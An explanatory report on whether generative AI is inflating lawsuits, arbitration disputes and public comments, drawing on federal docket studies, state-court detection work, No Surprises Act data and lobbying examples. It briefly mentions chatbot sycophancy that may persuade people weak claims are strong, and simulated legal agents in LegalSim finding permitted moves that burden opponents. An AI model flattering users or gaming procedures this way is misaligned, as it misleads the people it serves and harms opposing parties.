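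Cases have not become slower so far. An average over finished cases would make recent years look faster than they were, because any recent case that has already ended must have been quick. Shah and Levy therefore kept only cases that had had at least 180 days to finish and measured the share that finished within that time. The share for 2023 to 2025 was within the normal range for 2015 to 2019. They found the same at 90 days and at a year, though the one-year comparison has to leave out every case from 2025, the busiest year.

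So federal courts have been handling many more entries without taking longer over each case. Someone must be absorbing the extra work by skimming, working longer hours or spending less time on other things, but the docket data don't show who. Only Congress can add federal judges, so the courts can't hire more if the increase continues.

### Are the new cases weaker?

Shah and Levy checked whether easier filing had brought in weaker claims by looking at self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% of them before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%. They conclude that the quality of the cases has not detectably changed.

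Those percentages combine the additional cases with those people would have brought anyway, but a rough calculation can separate them. Before AI, about 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter ended within 180 days, including about 1,200 dismissals and 390 settlements. By the second quarter of 2025, there were just over 4,000, including just over 2,500 dismissals and 900 settlements. If 2,000 of these cases ended in the same proportions as before, about 65% of the additional cases were dismissed and about 26% settled. The additional cases therefore did slightly worse than the earlier ones on dismissals and slightly better on settlements.

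Success rates were one way to tell amplification from better access to justice, and here they mostly suggest better access. But a settlement can be fair compensation or a small sum the defendant paid to avoid the cost of a defence, and the court records don't show which. The calculation also leaves out every case that lasted longer than 180 days.

*The New Pro Se* examines the complaints themselves and reaches a gloomier result. It flags a complaint as AI if it scores highly across three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots favour and a varied vocabulary. Some human writing also scores highly, so the relevant figure is the increase since ChatGPT's release. Among complaints that people wrote freely instead of filling in a court form, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points.

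Among the closed cases, judges dismissed 61.1% of those with flagged complaints and 53.6% of those with unflagged ones. More of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered (47.8% against 39.0%). Their win rate was also lower (6.4% against 8.4%), but only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment, so that comparison rests on about three wins. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with 37% more legal citations per thousand words.

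These plaintiffs may have lacked facts rather than citations. A federal complaint has to state enough facts to make the claim plausible. If a former warehouse worker cites six discrimination cases but never explains who fired her, or why she thinks her age was the reason, a judge will probably dismiss her complaint, however polished it is. Besides the weaker cases that easy drafting may draw in, *The New Pro Se* points to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which may persuade people that a poor claim is a good one. The study can't separate these explanations.

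Its result is compatible with that of Shah and Levy. If 14% of complaints are AI-written and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point. Shah and Levy found a rise of three points, which they treat as little change. The two studies also make different comparisons. Shah and Levy compare all self-represented cases before and after AI, while this study covers two large categories of case and compares complaints that look AI-written with others from the same period.

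The gap in dismissals also doesn't show that AI makes a complaint worse. The flag catches people who paste in a chatbot's draft but misses those who use one for research or rewrite its output, so the unflagged group probably includes many careful users of AI. Inexperience could also contribute to the gap, since about 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared before in the study's sample, compared with 70% of the unflagged ones. Many recent cases are still open, and weak cases tend to close first, so both dismissal rates may fall as the rest finish.

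### Explanations other than AI

Shah and Levy call their study "necessarily descriptive". Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so they had no similar group without it and could only compare each court with its own past. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect, only that the figures are hard to explain unless AI played some part. They are less guarded in their conclusion, where they call the increase "technology-driven".

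Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the original paper goes further than its data allow. It offers several other explanations, most of which can be checked against the figures.

One possible explanation is debt. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind. According to Georgetown Law, people who fall behind on debts get sued, and someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't afford a lawyer either. But people sued by lenders are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. A lender would also normally sue over $2,000 in a state court, since federal courts hear ordinary contract disputes only if the parties are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake.

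Hardship could still lead more people to sue, such as homeowners trying to stop a foreclosure. Fee waivers help test this, because people who can't afford the $405 filing fee can ask not to pay it in advance. According to *The New Pro Se*, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. If those rates apply to all the filings it counts, the number of plaintiffs with waivers rose by about 30%, but plaintiffs without them accounted for roughly three quarters of the growth. Poverty may therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. It also doesn't obviously explain why each case generates more docket entries.

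Georgetown Law is more convincing when it says that hardship has raised these numbers before. By its reading of the same data, self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, and their share of the docket grew from 10% to 14%. The long period before AI therefore looks less stable than Shah and Levy suggest.

Another explanation is that the federal government stopped enforcing some laws. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The civil rights division of the Justice Department froze new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. People those agencies might have helped had to sue for themselves. This can't explain the growth in 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration took office in January 2025. But the largest increase came in the 2025 fiscal year, when self-represented people filed about 10,000 more cases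 than the year before. That was more than half of the total increase over the old average. Civil rights cases, where weaker government enforcement would matter a lot, were among the fastest-growing types.

AI text also became three times as common in the sampled complaints in 2025, so both explanations predict growth at the same time and in some of the same cases. National totals can't separate the two, but comparing civil rights claims that the Justice Department used to pursue with similar claims it never pursued might.

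Georgetown Law also points out that the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the early part looks like a recovery from the pandemic. In a second dataset that Shah and Levy use, which gives higher percentages throughout, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, fell to 12.5% in 2021, returned to 14.1% in 2022 and rose to 19.9% by 2025. *The New Pro Se* estimates that the share of cases with self-represented plaintiffs grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 percentage points a year afterwards, and allowing for the pandemic made almost no difference. The share climbed faster and faster as the tools spread, with no sudden jump at ChatGPT's release, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year.

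Still, AI probably didn't cause all of the increase after November 2022, especially at first. In 2023 the number of self-represented cases was already 18% above its old average, but only 1% of that year's sampled complaints contained AI text. Cases with lawyers also increased that year.

The last objection is that the AI detector may be unreliable. Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial product whose workings are secret, and Georgetown Law notes that the benchmark they cite for its accuracy did not include legal writing. Other detectors have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language, and some miss most AI text after someone paraphrases it. However, Pangram flagged only one of the 800 sampled complaints from 2019 to 2022, so it rarely mistakes older legal prose for AI. This is weaker evidence about self-represented people, who wrote few of the sampled complaints. If Pangram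 missed some AI text, the 18% figure is too low.

The number of self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, and that count doesn't depend on Pangram, the AI-text detector. But if Pangram were useless, there would be no direct evidence that AI had anything to do with the increase.

### State courts

State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil litigation. Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect there than in federal courts, because fees are lower and the rules for complaints are looser. But the effect could also be smaller, because easier drafting removes less of an obstacle where filing a claim was already easy.

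In the paper *Detection Objection*, Stanford researchers examined complaints from four state courts. Depending on its settings, their AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026. Legal writing repeats standard phrases and uses a narrow vocabulary, which gives a detector fewer cues for identifying AI text.

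The researchers therefore needed documents they knew came from AI. They used a public database of filings by lawyers and litigants in which judges had caught citations to cases that do not exist, an error typical of chatbots. They combined these filings with comparison documents to test detectors, then estimated how many new complaints looked more like the filings with fake citations than like complaints from before ChatGPT. The comparison with older complaints guards against a detector setting that flags nearly everything, because such a setting would flag those complaints too.

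By this method, the share of examined complaints in Santa Clara with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that San Francisco's share also passed a third and notes that the figures exclude debt collection. The share rose fastest among people without lawyers. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that signs of AI appeared in 72% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara in 2026, up from 19% in 2024, and in about a third of lawyers' complaints.

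The researchers call their estimates conservative. Their method could miss some careful users of AI, who may not write like people careless enough to file fake citations. If most self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara now draft with AI, the 18% figure from the federal sample, which includes many filings by lawyers, probably understates AI use among self-represented people.

But these are shares of complaints, and a share can rise without any increase in lawsuits if the same people file the same number and use ChatGPT to write them. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts says in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that court administrators do not know for certain whether state courts are getting more cases because of AI.

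Robinson sees a hint of AI's influence in contract cases, which are climbing while injury and property cases are not. She sees nothing in the economy that would explain the rise, though Georgetown Law would presumably disagree, given its figures on household debt. Many contract cases are claims by debt collectors, and Robinson says that either they or self-represented people could be using AI to write complaints. If it is mostly the collectors, the extra cases come from companies that already sued in bulk, often against people who never reply. That would be very different from what is happening in the federal courts, but a court could not tell the two apart from its total caseload alone.

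### Volume, cause and merit

The growth in self-represented federal cases and in activity per court is well established. Activity per case has also increased in the data so far, but only recently. In state courts, there is strong evidence of AI use, at least in the San Francisco Bay Area, but not of extra cases. None of these results necessarily applies to a tribunal in another country, where fees, forms and the role of lawyers may be quite different.

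AI very likely caused some of the federal increase, and a rough calculation suggests it could have caused much of it. In 2025, self-represented cases in excess of the old average came to about 7% of all federal civil filings, and the detector found AI text in 10.5% of complaints. AI could therefore account for the whole increase only if about two thirds of the complaints with AI text came from people who would not otherwise have sued on their own, and nobody knows whether they did. The detector probably missed some AI complaints, which would lower the required share, but lawyers wrote some of those it caught, which raises it. Asking plaintiffs whether they would have filed without a chatbot would help more than improving the detector.

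There is little evidence that AI has filled the federal courts with unusually weak cases. Most self-represented plaintiffs lost before AI tools were available, and most still lose. There is also no good evidence that AI improves an individual plaintiff's chance of winning. Because more people file, more reach a settlement, and many more have their cases dismissed. For someone with a valid claim who would once have given up, the chance of a settlement may be worth the risk of dismissal. Dismissal rates do not measure the burden on defendants and judges in the other cases.

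## What happens when both sides of a private dispute use AI?

The federal court figures don't show whether an AI-written filing from one side leads the other to write a longer response. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, argue that this is likely in American litigation and that clients will gain little from the extra work.

Their argument depends on the difference between what lawyers produce (outputs), such as motions, briefs and contracts, and what clients want (outcomes), such as a settled dispute or a protected right. In a lawsuit, the outcome often depends on how good a client's lawyers are relative to the other side's. If both sides' work improves equally, outputs rise and outcomes stay the same, as in the simplest contest model. Lawyers who bill by the hour also have little reason to stop producing more.

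Curl and colleagues point out that a litigant can gain by raising its opponent's costs as well as by improving its own case, since the side with higher costs usually settles on worse terms. Contest models leave out this tactic. The paper cites a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost $500,000 per side. Together, the two sides spent at least as much as the case was worth, which is hard to explain if each was only trying to persuade a judge.

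Some legal work doesn't have this problem. A well-drafted will is useful however good other people's are. Contracts are in between, because the parties bargain over a deal that should benefit both. Merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016, but John Coates, the law professor who measured them, thinks the extra pages were a worthwhile response to new legal risks. Litigation also has limits, since many courts cap the length of briefs and some legal questions are only so complicated. If the parties reach those limits, Curl and colleagues expect the judge's time to become the constraint.

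### What happened when documents went digital

Their main precedent is discovery, the exchange of documents before an American trial. Suppose a former employee sues a company for age discrimination and asks for every email about her dismissal. The company searches its records, decides which emails are relevant, holds back confidential advice from its lawyers and hands over the rest. It pays for the search and would prefer that she find nothing damaging.

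Each side can abuse this arrangement. She can ask for ten years of email from fifty managers, so that settling looks cheaper to the company than searching. The company can bury the one damaging email among the 200,000 pages it sends her. Curl and colleagues repeat a story about lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper to make them hard to read and their opponents sick.

When offices moved from paper to computers, the cost of legal discovery could have risen or fallen. Lawyers could search documents by keyword instead of opening boxes, but they had far more documents to search. Curl and colleagues conclude that discovery stayed expensive because lawyers used the surge in documents against each other.

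The figures behind this conclusion are weak. Engstrom and Engstrom's *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* cites an estimate that discovery makes up a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it heavily, but the estimate dates from 2000 and can't show what happened later. Fortune 200 companies reported that their average litigation costs in large cases rose from $66 million in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, a real increase of about 40% after inflation of about a quarter. That increase covers all litigation costs and doesn't show what discovery would have cost without search software. An association of defence lawyers estimated that parties hand over more than 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial, but its members' clients usually pay to produce those pages, so it may have an interest in emphasising the burden.

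Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to support causal claims. They cite Alexandra Lahav, a law professor who thinks discovery is less of a problem than lawyers say and wants courts to log discovery requests so that researchers can check. The precedent shows that cheaper document review doesn't necessarily make lawsuits noticeably cheaper, but it doesn't show that digitization made them more expensive.

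AI may also differ from earlier technology because it reads as well as writes. Burying an email in 200,000 pages works only if reading them is expensive. If the employee's AI can read them overnight, the company gains little by sending them.

Lawyers already use an older form of this technology, called technology-assisted review. They label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the software learns to sort the rest. Engstrom and Engstrom report that, when lawyers use it well, it finds about as many of the relevant documents as human reviewers do, includes fewer irrelevant ones and costs a fraction as much. But lawyers who mislabel a few documents in the sample can hide a whole category of evidence.

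Who benefits from the savings depends on the judge. If the judge lets the employee ask for more as each document gets cheaper, which is how Abramowicz reads the rules, the total cost stays about the same and more evidence comes out. If the judge keeps requests at the old level, continuing the case costs the company less, so it can hold out for a lower settlement.

In *LegalSim*, Badhe (2025) looked for abusive tactics by having simulated plaintiffs and defendants play out simplified lawsuits. The agents found sequences of permitted moves that ran up the opponent's costs or put it under time pressure. Because Badhe's scoring rewarded them for burdening the opponent, the result shows that a procedure's rules can allow such moves, but not how often a real client's AI would choose them.

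### Automated letters between firms and customers

Most consumer disputes end long before discovery, often after a few letters. *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, by the legal scholar Hoffman, describes a New York tenant named Svetlana whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395. The increase came days after she complained about laundry machines that had been broken for two years. She had ChatGPT draft a letter and asked it to add more legalese. The letter cited the rent stabilization code and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed.

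Firms are automating their side too. Allstate, a large American insurer, sends about 50,000 messages a day about claims. AI writes nearly all of them, and claims agents check them for accuracy. Hoffman expects consumers' and firms' bots to trade more and more letters about the meaning of words like "timely" and "reasonable".

The letters may also become less convincing. A good lawyer's letter used to cost enough to show that the sender was serious. If anyone can produce one in a minute, Hoffman argues, firms will ignore how good a letter is and look for things that are harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator, a hired lawyer or an appearance in small claims court. A tenant who could once have ended the dispute with a letter might now have to file a complaint before the landlord takes her seriously, so disputes could go further even if nobody wrote a longer letter. Svetlana's letter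 still worked, though Hoffman thinks this was partly because her landlord knew she could complain to the state housing agency.

Hoffman predicts that firms will also change their contracts. An AI can argue with a clear exclusion, but it will have more trouble arguing about "reasonable wear and tear" without the facts the landlord holds. Firms may therefore make their grounds for refusal vaguer and their procedures stricter, with short deadlines and long lists of required documents. Pasquale, who writes about AI agents that flag unwanted contract terms for consumers, also expects companies to find new ways to keep their advantage. Neither has data on how contracts are changing. If they are right, a consumer's AI may be most useful for sending the right form on time.

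Hoffman then argues in *Cheap Compute, Multiplying Contract Disputes* that consumers' new strength may not last. Hoffman believes AI companies are selling computing for less than it will cost in the long run, while investors and lenders cover the difference. Once prices rise, a big insurer can spread the cost of its system over millions of claims, but few customers will pay much to argue about $50. Hoffman also doesn't expect firms to hold back to protect their reputations, since a landlord with 30,000 flats, for example, hardly notices one unhappy tenant.

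This seems too pessimistic for a single letter. If a letter costs ten cents to generate and the price of computing rises tenfold, it will cost a dollar, which is still far less than a lawyer would charge. Hoffman's argument is stronger if results depend on how much computing each side buys. An insurer could generate a hundred replies, test them on a simulated arbitrator and send the best one, while the customer pays for a single draft. The insurer would then have an advantage even if computing never got more expensive.

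### American medical bills

Both sides of American health insurance have automated, and patients could appeal many more denials than they do. Hoffman cites figures from the law professor Jennifer Oliva showing that insurers on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces issued about 73 million denials in 2023 and patients appealed fewer than 1% of them. (Hoffman writes of 73 million people, but the number probably counts claims.) If AI helped patients appeal one more denial in every hundred, insurers would receive about 730,000 more appeals a year.

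Companies already sell AI-written appeal letters for $40 or $50, and magazines such as TIME explain how to use AI against insurers' automated denials, as in *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026). Hoffman also quotes a doctor who uses ChatGPT to make appeals long on purpose, to take up the insurer's time. This tactic is meant to burden an opponent, though the doctor may well be right about what the patient needs.

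Hospitals and insurers also accuse each other of using AI to gain an advantage in billing. *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) describes a Blue Cross Blue Shield study that found AI-assisted coding had raised costs by $942 million through 2025. Coding is the choice of billing codes, which determine what an insurer pays. Blue Cross Blue Shield plans are insurers, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Companies that make the tools say the problem is the billing system, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

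Better data exist on payment disputes under the No Surprises Act, which took effect in 2022. The Act protects patients from surprise bills, for example after an emergency room doctor outside their insurer's network treats them. The doctor and the insurer must instead settle the price. If 30 business days of negotiation fail, the doctor can go to arbitration, where each side names a price and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

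Regulators expected about 17,000 of these cases a year, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Daffodil Health unveils AI-powered payer platform for managing NSA disputes*. The parties started 679,156 in 2023 and more than 1.46 million in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis*. In 2025 the total was about 2.56 million. The half-yearly figures below come from *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, published by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency. "Providers" means doctors, hospitals and air ambulances.

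| | Disputes started | Decisions that providers won | Decisions within 30 business days | Disputes found ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 853,374 | 85% | 29% | 20% |
| January–June 2025 | 1,186,812 | 88% | 37% | 17% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,372,563 | 85% | 62% | 19% |

HaloMD, one of the three largest filers, represents doctors in these arbitrations and gets paid only if they win an award or settle. Its web page *No Surprises Act Leading Experts* advertises an "AI-driven infrastructure". Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia's *Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses HaloMD of using automation and AI to file thousands of disputes that it knew were ineligible. Federal judges have dismissed several insurers' suits against the company because they thought courts had no authority to intervene, according to Healthcare Dive (2026), so the dismissals don't settle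 whether the accusations are true. Insurers can also buy AI systems for handling these disputes, from companies such as Daffodil Health.

### How much of the growth did AI cause?

Even without AI, the rules gave doctors a strong reason to file. Suppose an insurer pays $200 for a treatment and the doctor asks for $600. If the arbitrator picks the doctor's price 85% of the time, the doctor can expect $540 on average before fees. In late 2025, the winning price was above the insurer's usual in-network rate in 87% of decisions. Awards for some services routinely came to 10 or 20 times that rate, according to HFMA's *New data on No Surprises Act IDR cases show providers won often*.

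The timing also suggests that the rules started the surge in disputes. The parties started 288,810 disputes in the first half of 2023, only months after ChatGPT appeared. That was 13 times as many as the government had expected, according to *No Surprises Act dispute volume 13 times higher than estimated* in Becker's Hospital Review. Chatbots can't have contributed much to that volume, though some firms may have used older automation by then.

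Smaller filers filed all of the extra disputes during 2025. The three biggest, HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health, accounted for 44% of disputes in the first half of the year and 38% in the second, or about 520,000 in each half. The smaller filers may have bought AI tools, or they may have noticed that doctors usually won.

AI probably matters most for small claims, which are worth filing only when preparation costs very little. Radiology, which includes many cheap scans, made up 15% of decisions in late 2025. Measuring AI's effect would require comparing similar doctors with and without AI tools, and nobody has published such a comparison.

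Some of the disputes also replaced older ones. Before 2022, a doctor who wanted more than the insurer paid could bill the patient for the rest, and patients often didn't know how to contest the bill. Moving these disputes to arbitration added cases to the government's records without creating new disagreements. But payouts reached almost $15 billion in 2025, more than six times what in-network care would have cost, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Healthcare Dive reports.

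The share of disputes that arbitrators decided within 30 business days more than doubled in a year, even though the number of new disputes rose by 61%. Unlike federal courts, the arbitrators can expand as cases increase, because they are private organizations that collect fees from the parties and can use the extra money to pay for staff. Regulators also approved two more arbitrators and added automatic checks to the filing website.

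Insurers have also been contesting disputes more often. An insurer that doesn't submit a price or pay its fees normally loses automatically. These automatic decisions, most of which went to doctors, fell from 22% of the total in early 2025 to 17% later that year. In the later period, insurers and other responding parties challenged the eligibility of 42% of disputes, although the arbitrators found only 19% ineligible. CMS says determining eligibility is the main cause of delay. Requiring both sides to submit the same few facts in a standard form could remove some of that work.

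### What lawyers do to each other

Research on human advocates gives a better idea of what happens when both sides have help. *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl, 2013) examines pay disputes between public employers and unions in New Jersey. As in the medical disputes, the arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. Hiring a lawyer improved a side's chances if the other side had none. When both sides had lawyers, the results were about the same as when neither did, except that both had paid legal fees. Each side still had good reason to hire a lawyer, because it did worse without one when its opponent had one.

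The parties chose whether to hire lawyers, so those who did may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. But the paper also reports a similar pattern in disputes over dismissals and child custody, which makes coincidence less likely.

In New Jersey, the main loss from this trap was the lawyers' fees. If an AI could do the same job for $5, both sides would use it and end up almost as well off as if neither had. This works best where the rules limit how much each side can submit, because without limits both sides could spend the savings on more argument.

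Lawyers can also make disputes less hostile. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, describe two clients who both prefer a cheap, honest exchange of information but fear that the other will take advantage. Each can hire a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating, who won't hide a document to please one client because the damage to that reputation would cost more than the client pays. A client who wants to turn aggressive has to replace the lawyer, and the other side can see the change and protect itself. Gilson and Mnookin thought this worked best among divorce lawyers, who often face the same opponents again.

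An AI system could, in principle, have this kind of reputation. A model that handles a million deposit disputes has a longer record than any lawyer, and outsiders can test its behavior. Its developer would also have more to lose from a scandal than it could earn from one dishonest landlord.

But the landlord can change an AI's behaviour without anyone noticing. A new instruction to delay every reply takes seconds to type, and the tenant still sees the same brand name. The landlord could also have a more aggressive model write the letters and send them through the respectable one. For the model's reputation to reassure the tenant much, the tenant would need a way to check which model was replying and what instructions it had. The model would also have to refuse some of the landlord's later orders, such as an order to hide the invoice for a broken fan. That need not be disloyal if the landlord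 chose the model because it would refuse. Gilson and Mnookin's cooperative lawyers are valuable to their clients for the same reason.

### Does AI help the weaker side more?

AI may matter more to someone with no lawyer than to a company with fifty, because it gives a defence to a person who would otherwise never have replied to a claim. The company already had competent briefs and now gets them more cheaply.

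Debt collection is the obvious place to look for this effect. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70% of Americans whom debt collectors sue lose automatically because they don't respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. New York offers a tick-box form, but one question is whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a defence based on the other side's unreasonable delay. If chatbots explained such terms and more defendants responded, more disputes would go to a contested decision, as many of them should. There is no sign of this yet in federal court, where self-representation among defendants has fallen, but most debt cases are in state courts.

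Mohamed and Curran (2026), lawyers who defend businesses, write that self-represented people can now send polished demands in large numbers, which raise defence costs even when the claims have no legal or factual support. A demand that is cheap to send and expensive to answer gives the sender some bargaining power, as in Thompson's example of the claimant with no case. AI can therefore strengthen the weaker party without making the result any fairer. This advantage should shrink as companies automate their replies, at least where a lawyer doesn't have to check each one.

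Engstrom and Engstrom doubt that technology will make the two sides more equal. They wrote before chatbots were common, and their best evidence concerns Colossus, a program that American car insurers have used since the 1990s to value injury claims. Before Colossus, a claims adjuster might multiply the medical bills by two or three and then change the result based on experience. With Colossus, the adjuster answers a long series of questions and the program suggests a settlement range. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's permission to settle outside that range.

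A review by the consulting firm McKinsey found that Allstate's payments fell by about 20% on claims processed through Colossus. Some of the savings may have come from paying less on inflated claims. Critics say some insurers adjusted the program to produce low offers, for instance by leaving large jury awards out of its data. Regulators who investigated Allstate found no systematic underpayment, though the company agreed to change how it handled claims.

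Newer tools also help companies choose which cases to fight. Walmart worked with a law firm and a technology company to develop a system that reportedly drafts documents and predicts how a case will end and what it will cost. With good predictions, a company can settle strong claims early and fight weak ones to the end. People with strong claims may get paid sooner, but the public record then fills up with cases that the company won, and later claimants and judges may take those results as typical.

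A consumer's chatbot can't easily make up for this, because it has no data on what the company paid in thousands of confidential settlements. AI might help with another weakness, which is that many cases earn lawyers too little to justify a trial. In 2005 the median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000, which would have earned the injured person's lawyer about $5,500, so insurers could make low offers without much fear of going to court. If AI did most of the preparation, more lawyers could afford to refuse those offers. Their clients would still have to wait for a trial, though, and many injured people need the money sooner.

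## Does AI turn lobbying and public consultation into a contest of volume?

Anyone may write to a legislator or answer a public consultation, so lobbying resembles a contest with many entrants more than a lawsuit does. It becomes a contest of volume only if officials give weight to the number of letters they receive. When a United States federal agency proposes a rule, it must respond to the significant points in public comments, but it does not count the comments as votes. Elected councillors and board members are free to consider how many people wrote on each side.

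### What a letter used to show

Suppose a council plans to close a library. About 200 residents depend on it, and 5,000 others would mildly prefer it to stay open. If a good letter takes an hour to write, perhaps 150 of the 200 write one and hardly anyone else does. The councillors can conclude that closing the library would hurt a fair number of people. If AI writes the letter in ten seconds, 3,000 may arrive, and the councillors can no longer tell which came from people who depend on the library. They also can't rule out that one person sent most of them.

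A sensible councillor would then give each letter less weight, which is hardest on the people who need the library. To show how much they care, they would have to do something that still takes time, such as speaking at an evening meeting, when some of them are at work.

A comment can be useful for its facts and arguments, or as evidence that someone cared enough to write. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, argue that automation separates these two uses. An AI-written comment may contain a good argument, but it is poor evidence of effort. Comments people write themselves lose value too, because readers can't tell them from AI-written ones. Hoffman made a similar prediction about lawyers' letters.

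*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) measures this loss on an online job platform. Before AI, workers who spent longer on an application wrote proposals better tailored to the job. With the platform's AI tool, the average proposal improved, but the workers who spent longest no longer wrote the best ones. Time spent also became a weaker guide to quality among applications written without the tool. More than three quarters of the earlier applications had taken less than two minutes, so even a very small effort can be informative.

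Some officials already dismiss consultation responses in batches. Schmitz and colleagues collected examples from German consultations on environmental impact and a Japanese one on energy policy. Dismissing batches kept the workload down, but anyone whose sincere response was in one of them lost their say.

### The flood of 2017

Consultations had this problem before modern AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal rules that made broadband companies treat all internet traffic equally. According to Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments in favour of repeal, and a 19-year-old student submitted millions against it. Both sides used software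 that was primitive by today's standards.

The FCC received about 25 million comments, more than half of the 42.3 million that *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gathered from 44 federal agencies over ten years. Unusually, the FCC cited individual comments in its decision, and an earlier study used in *DOCKET* matched about 1,200 pairs of comments and responses. The commission repealed the rules, as it had proposed before the comments arrived. The volume of comments seems to have helped neither side much, but it made real people's views much harder to find.

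Many of those comments were copies of a template, and software can group near-identical text. AI removes that defence by wording every letter differently. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials would notice that AI had written a letter. They sent roughly 35,000 emails on policy issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. People had written half, and GPT-3, an early language model, had written the rest. Legislators replied to the two kinds at similar rates, which the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, takes as evidence that legislators could not tell them apart.

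The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Models write far better than GPT-3 did, but legislators' staff have much more reason than they did in 2020 to suspect that a machine wrote an email. A reply is also just a courtesy and doesn't show that the email affected a vote.

### AI on both sides of the desk

Schneier and Sanders expect AI-written submissions and AI-assisted reading to drive each other. Campaigners used to choose between persuading 10,000 people to sign the same vague letter, which an agency could easily dismiss, and helping ten people write detailed ones. With AI they can have 10,000 detailed letters, and officials then need AI to read them. In their account, any advantage one side gains is likely to be temporary, and the AI companies profit whichever side is ahead.

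As evidence, Schneier and Sanders cite a 2025 estimate that a fifth of public submissions to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau involved AI. They don't name the study, but it is probably *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which examined 687,241 complaints to the bureau and estimated how much of the text AI had written or substantially changed. The estimated share was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which is the method's false positive rate, and rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

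The "fifth" is therefore about 18%, rounded up. More importantly, these were customers' complaints about banks and other financial companies. The complaints show that people use AI to write to an official body, but they are not comments on public policy.

For *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran the comments from two recent FCC proceedings through Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used, and found hardly any AI-written text. One proceeding drew only 61 comments and dealt with the replacement of old telephone networks, which few households would write about. This small check doesn't rule out a flood of AI comments on a more popular subject.

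Planning applications in Britain are a more likely target, because neighbours have a direct interest in the result. A service called Objector charges £45 to scan an application for possible policy breaches and write an objection, and a rival charges £99, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Peters writes in *Drowning in AI tide* that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester in 2025, but doesn't say where the count comes from.

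AI also makes it easier to find things to object to. Peters points out that a resident could have AI scan every planning notice within three miles and object to all of them. Companies can do the same with legislation. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, had a model from before ChatGPT judge whether proposed federal laws were relevant to particular companies, and it did better than always guessing "not relevant". A small firm that can't afford a lobbyist to watch Congress might now respond to dozens of bills.

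The head of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to a London nightclub in the names of invented neighbours, as Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist*. The court gave him a conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £111. Checking identities would stop this kind of fraud, but it wouldn't stop a thousand real neighbours from each generating an objection with AI.

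In principle, those thousand neighbours gain nothing from their numbers. Planning officers give an issue the same consideration whether one person or dozens raise it, according to *How AI is slowing down the planning system*. They still have to deal with every letter, and the repetition makes it harder to see what people are worried about. In the contest model, nobody would bother with volume if it had no effect on the result. Objectors may not know the rule, or they may hope that the number of letters will impress the councillors who vote on large applications.

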